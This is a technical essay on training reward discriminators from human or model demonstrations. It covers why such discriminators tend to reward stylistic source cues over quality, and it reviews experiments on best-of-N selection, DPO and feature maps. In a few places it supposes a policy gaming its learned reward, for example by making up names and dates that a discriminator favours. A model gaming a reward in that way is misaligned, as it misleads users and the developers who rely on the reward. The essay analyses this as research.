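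In newer texts, model writing is still more predictable than human writing on average. *Surprisal* is the negative log probability of a word given the words before it, so a predictable word has low surprisal. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found mean surprisal 6.51% lower in model text than in human text. But Chen and colleagues point out that models such as GPT-4 also favour words like "delve" and "intricate" in places where a general-purpose language model assigns them low probability. A detector that scores text with such a general-purpose model may mistake machine writing for human writing. A discriminator trained on the policy's own samples avoids this problem because it can learn which words that policy overuses.

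The evidence on variety is more mixed. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and asked them to write the opening paragraph. They used a formal grammar to classify the sentence structures and the grammatical types of words in each text. The journalists used a wider variety of sentence structures than any model tested. Older models without instruction training used more varied word types than the journalists, but newer ones such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 had lost much of that variety.

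Studies differ on whether human or machine text has the more varied vocabulary, though a discriminator can use a difference in either direction. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* reports that human reviewers repeated words less than any of the models, but it divides the number of distinct words by the total number. That ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, and the models wrote much longer reviews. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* uses a different measure and finds 31.83% more lexical diversity in the models' texts. Kendro and Maloney (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers on six aspects of vocabulary. The two newest models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most from the people, although GPT-4.5 had a more diverse vocabulary than the older models.

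A discriminator scores one response at a time, but it can still learn to penalize a story opening that the policy overuses, because its training data contains many stories with that opening, all labelled as policy samples. The policy's less usual phrasings then receive higher scores, even if they are no better.

### How small differences add up

None of these cues has to be strong, because a long response contains hundreds of tokens. A language model writes one token at a time, and we can describe a human writer in the same way, so the log density ratio of a whole response is a sum:

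$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it and $T$ is the number of tokens. Suppose the demonstrator's own tokens are on average 0.02 nats more probable under the demonstrator than under the policy. That is a difference of about 2% in probability, too small to notice in a single word, but over 500 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, which makes a typical demonstration about 22,000 times more probable under the demonstrator than under the policy.

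Ordinary word choices can produce a difference of that size. If the demonstrator uses each of 22 fairly common words once per thousand tokens and the policy uses each three times per thousand, word frequency alone contributes about 0.02 nats per token.

Some individual terms are evidence for the wrong writer, but they matter less in longer texts. The expected sum grows in proportion to $T$, while its random variation grows only with the square root of $T$ if the terms are roughly independent. Sun and colleagues found that their classifier's accuracy rose as they gave it more of each response, and began to level off at around 256 tokens.

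### The limit on any detector

A detector's AUC is the probability that it rates a random machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a random human text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves an upper bound on AUC based on the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text. TV is the largest possible difference between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that fall in the same set. If the set with the largest difference contains 70% of the machine texts and 20% of the human ones, TV is 0.5.

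A detector with a threshold also picks out a set, namely the texts it flags as machine-written. The fraction of machine texts it flags can therefore exceed the fraction of human texts it flags by at most TV, and can never exceed one. Taking the area under this limit gives

$$\mathrm{AUC}\;\le\;\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUC can be at most 0.68. If the distance is 0.5, the AUC can be at most 0.875. These limits hold for any two distributions over whole texts and any detector that sees one text at a time, but a real classifier may not reach them.

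*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the best possible detector compares the text's probabilities under the two writers, as an ideal discriminator does. The table applies this to the example of 0.02 nats per token, assuming that token contributions are small and independent, so that their sum roughly follows a bell curve. If $K$ is the total difference in nats, the ideal AUC is about $\Phi(\sqrt K)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $x$.

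| Tokens | Total nats | TV | Upper bound on AUC | Ideal classifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.9997 | 0.9992 |

An ideal classifier would get almost every pair of 500-token responses right, even if the two writers were equally good.

The bound alone doesn't prove that better models will be undetectable, though people sometimes cite it as proof. That conclusion also requires the assumption, made in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, that more advanced models imitating a given body of human text have a smaller TV from it. The paper's evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial sequences and from the GPT-2 family, where larger models were closer to human text by a rough estimate. GPT-2 learned only to predict text, but developers also train current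 assistants to be helpful. Studies by Gude and colleagues and by Kendro and Maloney found newer models less like human writers than older ones in some respects. A discriminator may therefore still find source cues as a policy improves.

Chakraborty and colleagues add that detection gets easier with several texts from the same source. TV approaches one exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, so someone who suspects that an online account is a bot can combine its posts to check. A reward model that scores a single response can't combine samples, but it usually doesn't need to if the response is several hundred tokens long.

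### Why a classifier learns these cues first

Neural networks can easily find cues to a text's source. Sun and colleagues trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on counts of single words and word pairs. It identified the right chat model 85.5% of the time with no information about word order beyond adjacent words. With only 10 training samples, their neural classifier reached 40.3% accuracy on the four open-weight models, compared with 25% for guessing.

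Training also favours common and predictive cues. Each training text pushes the classifier's weights in proportion to its current error, the label minus the output $D$. In the four-answer example, the two writers differ by 80 percentage points in style and 20 in correctness. Before training, $D$ is 0.5 for every text, and the average push on the weight for style is 0.20, four times the 0.05 for correctness. Once the classifier has learned style, its errors are smaller and the average push on the weight for correctness falls to 0.018.

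Even this calculation favors correctness too much, because it assumes that the network can detect both properties equally easily. A bullet point is a single character, but the network has to do arithmetic to check that six people need 450 grams of rice. To check a long proof or a medical recommendation, it may need abilities that the policy lacks. The discriminator that Damani and colleagues trained on program repairs learned to reward small edits but not working code.

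Reward models can still rely on such shortcuts when they are trained on human preferences. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model from Qwen3-4B on human preferences and tested it on RM-Bench, which sorts pairs of responses by difficulty. The model chose the better response in 91.3% of easy pairs but only 41.3% of hard ones, where surface features are a less reliable guide to quality. Its accuracy on hard pairs was below the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that the features it relied on often favored the worse response.

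Liu and colleagues then altered the formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases of preferred responses while trying to preserve their content. If a change shifted the reward model's judgement a lot, they gave that training pair less weight. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose to 50.0%, with almost no change on the easy ones. The improvement depended on repeating this check throughout training. When they ran it only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%. They suggest that the model had not yet formed the shortcuts the check was meant to find.

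A discriminator trained on demonstrations has less protection against shortcuts than a reward model trained on preferences. In preference data, a person can choose a short, plain answer over a long, formatted one, and such examples penalize the reward model for relying on formatting. The discriminator's labels record only whether a person or a model wrote the text, so training penalizes it for relying on a source cue only when a writer happens to depart from habit.

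### Detectable text can still be good

Ippolito and colleagues reported in 2020 that automatic systems detected machine-generated text most easily when it fooled people. Sampling that avoids improbable words can prevent the odd choices a reader would notice, but it also makes the text statistically unusual, which a classifier can detect.

Paech and colleagues provide evidence that at least some source cues have little to do with quality. They trained Gemma 3 12B to avoid its overused phrases, and the frequency of those phrases fell by 83% to 92%. GPT-5 graded the stories for coherence, repetition, formatting and overall quality, and its scores were within 1% of those for the original model. When they blocked the phrases during generation, without changing the model's weights, the frequency fell to zero and the scores rose slightly. A language model judge may tolerate machine clichés more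 than a human reader would, so we can't conclude from these scores that people would rate the stories the same. But if the phrases had been essential to the stories, removing them should have made the writing worse.

The training that makes machine text detectable can also lead preference-based reward models to favour it. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) tested an existing reward model, trained on human preferences, on stories by humans and by GPT-4. With no further training, it scored the GPT-4 story higher in 92.8% of random pairs. Three other reward models showed the same tendency. The tendency was weaker on biomedical text by experts, and the first model's average across stories, news and biomedical text was 79.0%.

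The paper attributes the GPT-4 stories' high scores to developers training language models to maximise predicted human preference, which can push their scores above those of human writing. It compares this to a Go program that surpasses human players after training to win. But a Go program is rewarded for the result of the game, while a language model is rewarded according to another model's prediction of what people like. The scores alone don't show whether the GPT-4 stories were better or the reward model had learned to favour the style of aligned models.

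Lee and colleagues also trained the reward model further to prefer machine text over human text, and the resulting detector ranked 98.8% of the story pairs correctly. Reversing its score gives a discriminator that treats the human stories as demonstrations and would disagree with the original preference model on at least 91.6% of the pairs. Two reward models that both sound plausible when described could therefore rank nearly every pair of human and machine stories in opposite order.

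Two other detectors show how much a model's ranking of human and machine text depends on the training labels. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 500 pairs of human passages and machine revisions of them, always marking the revision as preferred. Dai, Jiang and Deng (2025), in *HLPD*, paired the same human passages with new machine revisions and marked the human version as preferred. Both teams started from the formula behind direct preference optimization, although Dai and colleagues changed the loss to suit small training sets. Both detectors were effective, and *HLPD* did better on text from newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Nobody had judged whether the revisions improved the passages, so the labels recorded only whether a version was human or machine-revised.

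The two kinds of reward model can also disagree in best-of-N sampling if the policy's responses differ in the same cues. If the demonstrators write short, plain answers, the discriminator may choose the policy's shortest and plainest response, while a preference model biased toward length and formatting chooses the longest. The developer could not tell from either choice which answer is correct.

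### Cues that are also defects

Some signs that a text is machine-generated are also signs of poor writing. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* includes a Czech text in which Gemini 1.5 Pro broke down and repeated the word for "against" over and over. A discriminator should lower the reward for such a response, since people rarely write like that and no reader would want it. But a capable policy rarely breaks down like this, so a training set may contain too few examples for the discriminator to learn the pattern.

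Repetition across responses can also be a defect, even when each response is acceptable. A person who asks for ten stories may reasonably object if several heroines are called Elara. Paech and colleagues assume that overused phrases make writing worse. Their results don't rule this out, because a judge who reads one story at a time can't see how often its phrases appear in the others.

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* argues that limited phrasing also limits content. In its data, the same three words led to a wider range of fourth words in human writing than in machine writing, and it concludes that a person would probably express more ideas in the same number of words. The finding is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a writer can vary phrases without adding ideas. Readability gives a more direct reason to think that some cues matter. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*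 uses a model to predict that people will spend longer on each word of machine text than of human text, even though the words are easier to predict from context. However, a longer reading time per word isn't always a fault, and the prediction is only a model's.

Gude and colleagues found that newer models used fewer names, dates and measurements than journalists did in news paragraphs, and added modifiers and lists that increased length without necessarily adding content. Readers would probably prefer the journalists' details, but the models had seen only a headline and three words, so they could have supplied many of those details only by inventing them. A discriminator trained on these paragraphs would reward specific names and dates, and the policy could earn that reward by making them up.

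## Choosing the texts to compare and the features to show

Before training a discriminator, a developer chooses the texts for its two classes and the features of those texts to include in its input. A source cue can affect the reward only if it differs between the classes and is present in the input. A developer can therefore try to suppress a cue by filling both classes with texts that share it or by removing it from the input.

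### Three ways to pair the texts

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar tested the choice of texts. Their setting has three writers: an initial policy, an outside demonstrator (GPT-4), and the SFT policy that they get by fine-tuning the initial policy on the demonstrations. They trained one discriminator on each pair of writers:

- demonstrations against samples from the initial policy
- demonstrations against samples from the SFT policy
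- samples from the SFT policy against samples from the initial policy.

The last pairing leaves the demonstrations out of the discriminator's training data and gives the label 1 to the SFT policy's imitations of them. Sun and van der Schaar recommend it because the SFT policy is a modified copy of the initial policy, so the differences between their texts should come mainly from training on the demonstrations. The pairing also suits best-of-N selection because the candidates come from the SFT policy, whose texts were used to train the discriminator.

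They ran the comparison on two tasks from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection of conversations. For harmlessness, they trained GPT-2 on 25,600 GPT-4 responses, and for helpfulness, they trained Gemma 2B on 42,700. They then used each discriminator to select the best of N samples from the SFT policy and scored the selections with public reward models trained by other groups. They capped responses at the average length of the demonstrations (48 tokens for harmlessness and 128 for helpfulness), which limited the effect of length.

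The table gives the harmlessness results. The win rate is the share of chosen responses that scored higher than a single deterministic response.

| How the reward was trained | Score, N = 2 | Score, N = 10 | Score, N = 50 | Win rate, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT samples vs initial samples | 1.90 | 2.17 | 2.33 | 80.5% |
| Demonstrations vs initial samples | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 19.3% |
| Demonstrations vs SFT samples | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.31 | 16.7% |
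| Human preferences | 1.86 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 73.5% |

Choosing at random would give the same average score at every N. With demonstrations as the positive examples, the score fell as N grew, so these discriminators chose worse than random. A developer who used one to choose from 50 samples would have got a worse answer than by choosing from two.

On the helpfulness task, the discriminator trained on SFT and initial samples again did best. As judge, GPT-4 preferred the discriminator's choices to the SFT policy's ordinary responses in 93.2% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary responses in 2.9%. Against the preference-based reward model's choices, the discriminator's won 31.8% and lost 38.3% of comparisons on helpfulness, and won 42.2% and lost 22.7% on harmlessness. GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The public reward models don't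 have that particular conflict, and they gave the same result as GPT-4 on harmlessness.

### Why the demonstrations made selection worse

The ideal scores for the three pairings are related. If $p$ is the demonstrator, $\pi_0$ the initial policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the fine-tuned one, then

$$\log\frac{p}{\pi_0}=\log\frac{p}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{\pi_0}.$$

The score for demonstrations against initial samples is the sum of the other two scores. One of these measures what fine-tuning changed, and ranking by it alone selected good responses. The other measures what fine-tuning failed to copy, and ranking by it alone selected bad ones. Ranking by the sum did almost as badly, so if the trained discriminators were close to ideal, the differences that the SFT policy failed to copy must have dominated the ranking.

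These leftover differences may have had little to do with harmlessness. The average demonstration scored 1.70 on the public reward model and the average SFT response 1.79, so by this measure GPT-2 was already slightly better than GPT-4. Rewarding harmlessness would not help a discriminator tell the two apart, and the discriminator may even penalise it. But the responses it selected at N = 50 averaged 1.31, far below both averages. The discriminator may have selected GPT-2 samples that were worded like GPT-4's but were poor responses.

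GPT-2 was already old and weak in 2024, and the gap between it and GPT-4 is much larger than in most pairs a developer would use now. The helpfulness experiment is closer to current practice, but Gemma 2B is also small. The size of the effect could be very different with a policy that can match its demonstrator's style.

### What imitations leave out

When the positive examples are the SFT policy's imitations of the demonstrator, the discriminator can reward only what the policy learned from fine-tuning. If the demonstrator checks its arithmetic but the policy doesn't learn to, the arithmetic will be equally bad in both classes and the score won't measure its quality.

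Comparing two versions of one model also makes the discriminator optional, because a developer can compute $\log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$ directly from the models' probabilities. Sun and van der Schaar tried this on the harmlessness task. At N = 50, the chosen responses scored 2.38, compared with 2.33 using the discriminator, a difference within the error ranges. The direct calculation takes more computing resources because both language models must be in memory to score each response.

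The formula rewards everything that fine-tuning made more likely. If the developer then trains the SFT policy on this reward with a KL penalty toward the SFT policy and β = 1, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\cdot(\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}/\pi_0)$. A kind of response that fine-tuning made three times as likely becomes three times as likely again, before normalisation. Sun and van der Schaar call this extrapolation and hope it will let the policy exceed the demonstrator. It also amplifies any stylistic habit that the policy picked up from the demonstrations.

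This stylistic trace can be large, as the four-answer example shows. Suppose fine-tuning raises the model's use of the human style from 10% to 70% but its accuracy only from 60% to 65%. Switching to the human style then adds 3.04 to the score, while correcting a wrong answer adds 0.21. That ratio is 14 to 1, compared with about 4.5 to 1 when the original demonstrations were the positives. After training on this score with β = 1, the policy would use the human style 98% of the time and be correct 70% of the time.

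Fine-tuning may well be this uneven. On program repair, Damani and colleagues found that SFT taught a model to make small edits like a human programmer's but did little to improve its accuracy. The imbalance would do less harm in best-of-N than in reinforcement learning, because most of the SFT policy's candidates would already be in the human style and the discriminator could choose a correct one among them.

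The pairing also depends on SFT improving the policy. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Wiliński and colleagues report that the SFT policy won 79.0% of its decided comparisons against the original, so the two sets of samples differed in judged quality. Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, won 50.1% of its decided comparisons against its original. The judge decided 527 of the 800 comparisons, which suggests that the responses often differed, but neither version was better overall. A discriminator trained on the two sets of Gemma samples would have little besides style to learn from.

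SFT can also make a policy worse. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on human stories from Reddit, and its win rate against human stories fell. The fine-tuned model's stories became less coherent and got stuck in repetitive loops. If a developer labelled these stories 1 and the original model's stories 0, the discriminator could learn to reward loops. The developer would catch this problem by having people or a trusted judge compare the two models' stories before training a discriminator.

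### Other ways to share a source

A developer can also compare texts that the same model wrote under two different prompts. Wiliński and colleagues did this to check their method, comparing GPT-5.1's responses under the instructions that produced their demonstrations with its responses under a neutral prompt. A discriminator of the type they use separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.676. The AUC was 0.875 when it compared the demonstrations with responses from GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight model.

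The drop suggests that the discriminator relied largely on differences between the models. Some of those differences may be in quality, since GPT-5.1 is the stronger model even with a neutral prompt. But a developer who wants to reward the behaviour described in the instructions could train on the two sets of GPT-5.1 responses. This would give the discriminator fewer authorship cues to learn, although instructions can change tone and layout as well as substance.

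A corrupted copy of a demonstration can also serve as a negative example. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes corrupted expert texts among its ablations, alongside training on only the contrast between policy and expert. Changing one step of an expert's proof so that it no longer follows leaves the style the same and the length almost the same, so a discriminator has to find the error to tell the copy from the original. But whoever makes the changes decides which errors the discriminator learns about, and these may differ from the errors a policy makes.

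### Preference optimisation on the same pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can use the same pairs. With a demonstration $y^+$ as the preferred response and a policy sample $y^-$ as the rejected one, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The method raises the demonstration's probability relative to the sample's, and the labels still record only who wrote each text. The reported results conflict.

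Sun and van der Schaar got better results from DPO on GPT-4's demonstrations than from DPO on the human preference data, on both of their tasks. Wiliński and colleagues got no improvement from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, with a win rate of 46.9%, and only a slight, uncertain one after SFT. The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Sun and van der Schaar | Wiliński and colleagues |
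|---|---|---|
| Starting models | GPT-2, Gemma 2B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Gemma 3 4B, and SFT versions of both |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 1 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Compared with | DPO on human preferences | The original instruct model |
| Judge | Public reward models | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

*InverseRLignment* compares two versions of the policy that differ in their data as well as their labelling. One learned from GPT-4's responses and the other from those in an older preference dataset. Sun and van der Schaar found that SFT on the preferred responses in that dataset barely helped either, which suggests that GPT-4's texts were better training material. GPT-2 also had much more to learn from GPT-4 than an instruction-tuned model has to learn from GPT-5.1.

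The 46.9% may reflect weak training as much as bad labels. Gemini judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and Wiliński and colleagues counted a tie when its two choices disagreed. DPO from the instruct model tied in 344 of 800 comparisons, compared with 139 for SFT, so its responses were probably often close to the original model's. A low learning rate, a single pass and a high β would all limit how far the policy moved.

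The loss can also become small without much change in the responses. At β = 0.5, it falls from 0.693 to 0.018 once the expression in square brackets reaches 8. If each response has 300 tokens, an average change of 0.013 nats per token is enough. A policy could achieve this through many tiny shifts toward the demonstrator's wording, without changing what an answer says.

For Gemma, Wiliński and colleagues reused the rejected responses sampled from Qwen, so each pair compared GPT-5.1 with Qwen and none included Gemma's own mistakes. DPO reached 47.1% when it started from the instruct model and 54.2% when it started from the SFT policy, compared with 50.1% for SFT alone. As with Qwen, the improvement over SFT was small and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

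SPIN, a 2024 method, repeats the procedure with fresh samples. It applies DPO in rounds, with demonstrations as the preferred responses and the current policy's samples as the rejected ones. On the harmlessness task, Sun and van der Schaar measured scores of 1.75, 1.75 and 1.77 after three successive rounds, compared with 1.79 for the SFT policy before the first round. Best-of-10 selection by their discriminator trained on SFT and initial samples scored 2.17. That comparison favours their method, because it uses ten samples per answer and SPIN uses one, but three rounds of DPO still failed to improve on SFT.

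### Eight numbers instead of a text

A developer can keep the demonstrations as positive examples and restrict what the discriminator reads. A *feature map* $\phi$ reduces a response to chosen properties $z=\phi(y)$, and all responses with the same properties get the same score. The ideal ratio is then an average over those responses:

$$\frac{p(z\mid x)}{\pi(z\mid x)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

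In the original four-answer example, the full ratio is 12 for a correct answer in the human style and 0.15 for a correct answer in the model style. A discriminator shown only whether an answer is correct gives both the same score, 1.33, which is the average of their ratios weighted by how often the policy writes each. It gives wrong answers 0.5. Best-of-16 selection with this score would almost always return a correct answer, compared with 81% of the time when the discriminator was also shown style.

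The feature map in PARED, the method of Wiliński and colleagues, has eight features:

- **Helpfulness and harmlessness.** Gemma 3 27B rates the response from 1 to 10 on each, using two fixed prompts.
- **Topic.** A statistical model finds five groups of words that tend to occur together, and five numbers give the share of the response that belongs to each group.
- **Length.** This is the number of tokens divided by 2,048.

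The discriminator is a logistic regression with 44 terms, including the squares and pairwise products. A developer can read every weight and see, for instance, whether length raises or lowers the score. Wiliński and colleagues fit separate weights for adults and children, so the same property can affect the score differently for the two audiences.

PARED compares demonstrations with the policy's own samples, one of the pairings that made selection worse than random in the GPT-2 experiment. Its reward, computed from only eight features, was at least somewhat useful, since its best-of-16 choices won 58.2% of decided comparisons against random candidates. The restricted input may explain the better result, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and judges. Nobody has tried both inputs in the same experiment.

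Two of the eight features, the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, are quality scores. To find out how much they contribute, Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies to maximise the plain average of the two, without a discriminator. The table shows win rates against each original instruct model.

| Starting point and reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, average of the two ratings | 72.4% | 68.4% |
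| Instruct model, PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT policy, average of the two ratings | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| SFT policy, PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |

Learning the weights from demonstrations helped a lot for Qwen after SFT but didn't help in the other three cases. With Gemma, the plain average did much better from both starting points. Much of PARED's success therefore comes from using an evaluator that reads and rates each response.

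The prompts for that evaluator contain detailed value judgements. The helpfulness prompt caps the score of a refusal at 2, even when the request is dangerous. The harmlessness prompt assigns a score of 9 or 10 to a flat refusal to help with a kidnapping. These rules come from the developers, and the demonstrations determine only how the discriminator combines the resulting scores. PARED needs no preference labels for its task, as Wiliński and colleagues claim, but somebody must still write down what counts as helpful and harmless.

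The choice of features also affects results when the discriminator keeps adapting to the policy. Wiliński and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment without length as a feature, and retrained the discriminator throughout in both versions. When training started from the instruct model, the win rate was 84.6% without length and 72.1% with it. When it started from the SFT policy, the win rate was 84.6% without length and 85.8% with it. They judged the two versions in separate batches, so small differences mean little, but the twelve-point gap is hard to dismiss. A developer would have had to suspect that length was affecting the results to run this test.

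### Summaries instead of stories

Damani and colleagues compared two inputs to a discriminator in one experiment. They trained a policy to write stories, using a reward that combined a language model's judgement of quality with the score of a discriminator trained on human stories. The discriminator read either the full story or a description of its plot, style and tone written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

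The discriminator that read full stories relied heavily on length, and the policy's response lengths swung up and down during training. The quality reward was also lower and training less stable than when the discriminator read descriptions. A plausible explanation is that the discriminator learned that the policy's stories were too short, the policy lengthened them until they were too long, and the retrained discriminator then favored shorter ones.

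This is good evidence that full text can be a bad input, because only the discriminator's input differed between the versions. It doesn't show that length was the cause, because a description also hides sentence rhythm, vocabulary and formatting, and the experiment didn't test these separately. Damani and colleagues say only that the improvement likely came from removing superficial variation.

Sometimes the feature map only has to remove an obvious giveaway. In Damani and colleagues' program-repair experiment, the policy wrote out its reasoning before each fix, while the human examples contained only finished code. The researchers deleted the reasoning before passing the fix to the discriminator, which could otherwise have identified every policy sample by its reasoning section. But the discriminator still received the whole program, so the size of the edit remained an easy cue.

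A description of a text can also reveal which model wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained classifiers that could often identify a chat model from another model's summary of its response. Models differ in what they write about and how much detail they include, and a summary preserves some of these differences. PARED's topic features could reveal the source in a similar way. They come from word counts over both demonstrations and policy samples, so a group of words may reflect the vocabulary one model uses often instead of a subject.

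### Constraints that don't name the features

Several methods try to avoid choosing features by hand, which takes knowledge of the task. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) takes the features from a frozen language model's internal activations. Its method, energy-based fine-tuning, trains the policy so that its responses to a prompt have the same average features as the demonstrations. The reward is derived from the difference in averages, without a discriminator.

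A simple version shows how a difference in averages can serve as a reward. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, $w^\top\phi(y)$, and the weights have total length 1. The weights that most favour the demonstrator point in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\phi(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\phi(y)].$$

If the demonstrations are correct 20 percentage points more often than the policy's samples and use bullet points 75 points less often, correctness gets a weight proportional to 0.20 and bullet points get one proportional to −0.75. As with a discriminator, the size of each weight depends on how much the demonstrations and samples differ on that feature, so a large difference in style can still outweigh a smaller one in quality. The reward is zero when the averages match on every feature.

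Jelassi and colleagues tested their method on two kinds of coding task and on translation. It achieved higher accuracy than SFT and matched reinforcement learning that uses a program to check answers. So the features of a general language model can indicate whether an answer is right, at least on tasks where the demonstrations are reliable. The developer can't inspect these features by name, though, and a language model's activations almost certainly encode length and formatting too. The method's practical objective also includes the usual SFT loss, so the reward doesn't account for the whole improvement.

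Damani and colleagues object that energy-based fine-tuning matches a fixed set of statistics, whereas a retrained discriminator can find differences that nobody specified in advance. This helps when the difference is a defect, such as a story that loops, but the discriminator also penalizes harmless habits of wording.

Robotics researchers met these problems earlier with camera images. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) shows that discriminators for robot control used irrelevant details of the scene to recognise the expert, which lowered task performance. The paper explains that, at first, the discriminator can use either the robot's performance or an irrelevant detail to tell it from the expert. As the robot improves, its performance becomes less informative, so the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant details. The paper's remedy is to restrict the discriminator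 to patterns relevant to the task, which again requires some way to specify what is relevant.

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) avoids that question by limiting how much information about its input the discriminator can retain. This makes the discriminator less accurate and keeps its feedback useful to a learner that is still far from the expert. Simulated characters trained with this limit learned from raw video to perform skills such as running, and the method substantially outperformed earlier ones.

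This limit controls how much information the discriminator can keep, but not which kind. In the four-answer example, an answer's style gives 0.53 bits of information about who wrote it, while its correctness gives 0.03 bits. Style and correctness are each a single yes-or-no fact, so a discriminator that can keep only one would keep style. A bottleneck could remove subtle cues that take a lot of information to represent, but it would keep bullet points and might remove a careful check of a proof.

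*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) says the discriminator should avoid spurious features, which it defines as those that don't generalise outside the training set, and rely on features whose link to the expert does. For example, a model that tells cows from camels by the background of the photograph fails on a cow in a desert. Source cues in text usually don't fit this definition of spurious. If GPT-5.1 tends to open its responses in a particular way, it'll do so on new prompts too, so the opening predicts authorship as reliably there as in the training data.

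Invariance might work better with several demonstrators. If doctors from twenty hospitals answer the same questions, their formatting and phrasing will vary, but most should share good judgement. A discriminator that had to work equally well for every hospital could rely less on any one hospital's habits. It could still use whatever distinguishes all the doctors from the policy, such as brevity.

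A narrower input can also make the discriminator less confident without improving the policy. *TAD* (2026) trains robot policies on a teacher's recorded movements. One variant reduced the discriminator's input to eight joint positions and also changed the reward formula, the penalty on large weights and the reuse of older samples. The discriminator's accuracy at separating teacher from learner, which had been almost perfect, settled at about 78%. The robot succeeded in 26.2% of trials, close to its success rate before this training. Because four things changed together, the result doesn't show that narrow inputs are useless, but it does show that a less confident discriminator isn't necessarily a better reward.

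### What a feature map can't settle

Hiding features removes only the cues that the developer has thought of. Length and markup are easy to list, but studies have also found that machine text has favourite openings and sentence structures, and many small differences in word frequency. Permitting only a short list of features is safer than hiding a long one, because it excludes cues by default. Permitted features such as topics or summaries can still carry some of these cues indirectly.

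A short list of features also excludes most of what makes a response good. Two medical answers may have the same length, topic and ratings while one gives the wrong dose. PARED would give them the same reward unless Gemma 3 27B detected the error. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can't recover any behaviour that the features don't expose. For stories, a description of plot and tone omits the sentences themselves, so a discriminator given only the description can't reward good prose.

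Which features the developer should show depends on the purpose of the demonstrations. If a company wants a model to learn its support staff's tone, the features must include tone, and some harmless habits of phrasing will come with it. If it wants only correct answers about its products, it should hide tone. The developer can't make this choice from the data, because in both cases the labels record who wrote each text.

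Even when the features are chosen perfectly, the data determines which answers the reward favors. In the earlier example, where the model is correct 90% of the time and the humans 80%, a discriminator given only correctness scores wrong answers higher, because humans give more of them. Best-of-16 selection would then return a correct answer only if all sixteen were correct, which happens 19% of the time. When the discriminator was also given style, the figure was 70%, because style diluted the preference for wrong answers, so removing this cue to the source made the reward worse.

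A developer could forbid the discriminator from giving correctness a negative weight. This rule is sensible, but it comes from the developer's knowledge that correct answers are better. A developer who can measure correctness well enough to use it as a feature could also reward it directly, and use the demonstrations only to decide how much it should matter relative to everything else.

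## Testing whether the reward follows quality or source

A developer can test a discriminator before using it to select responses or train a policy. Most of the checks below need a few hundred judgements of quality, far fewer than it takes to train a reward model on preferences. The checks appear in the order a developer would run them.

### Compare the AUC with the results of selection

The AUC on held-out texts, usually the first figure available, measures how well the discriminator recognises the author, so a high value isn't evidence of a useful reward. The table shows this for three discriminators in the original four-answer example. For pairs of the model's own answers, one correct and one wrong, the middle column gives the share in which the correct answer scores higher, counting ties as half.

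| What the discriminator uses | AUC for author | Correct answer scores higher | Correct after best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 0.90 | 50% | 60% |
| Style and correctness, with ideal weights | 0.92 | 91% | 81% |
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 100% | almost 100% |

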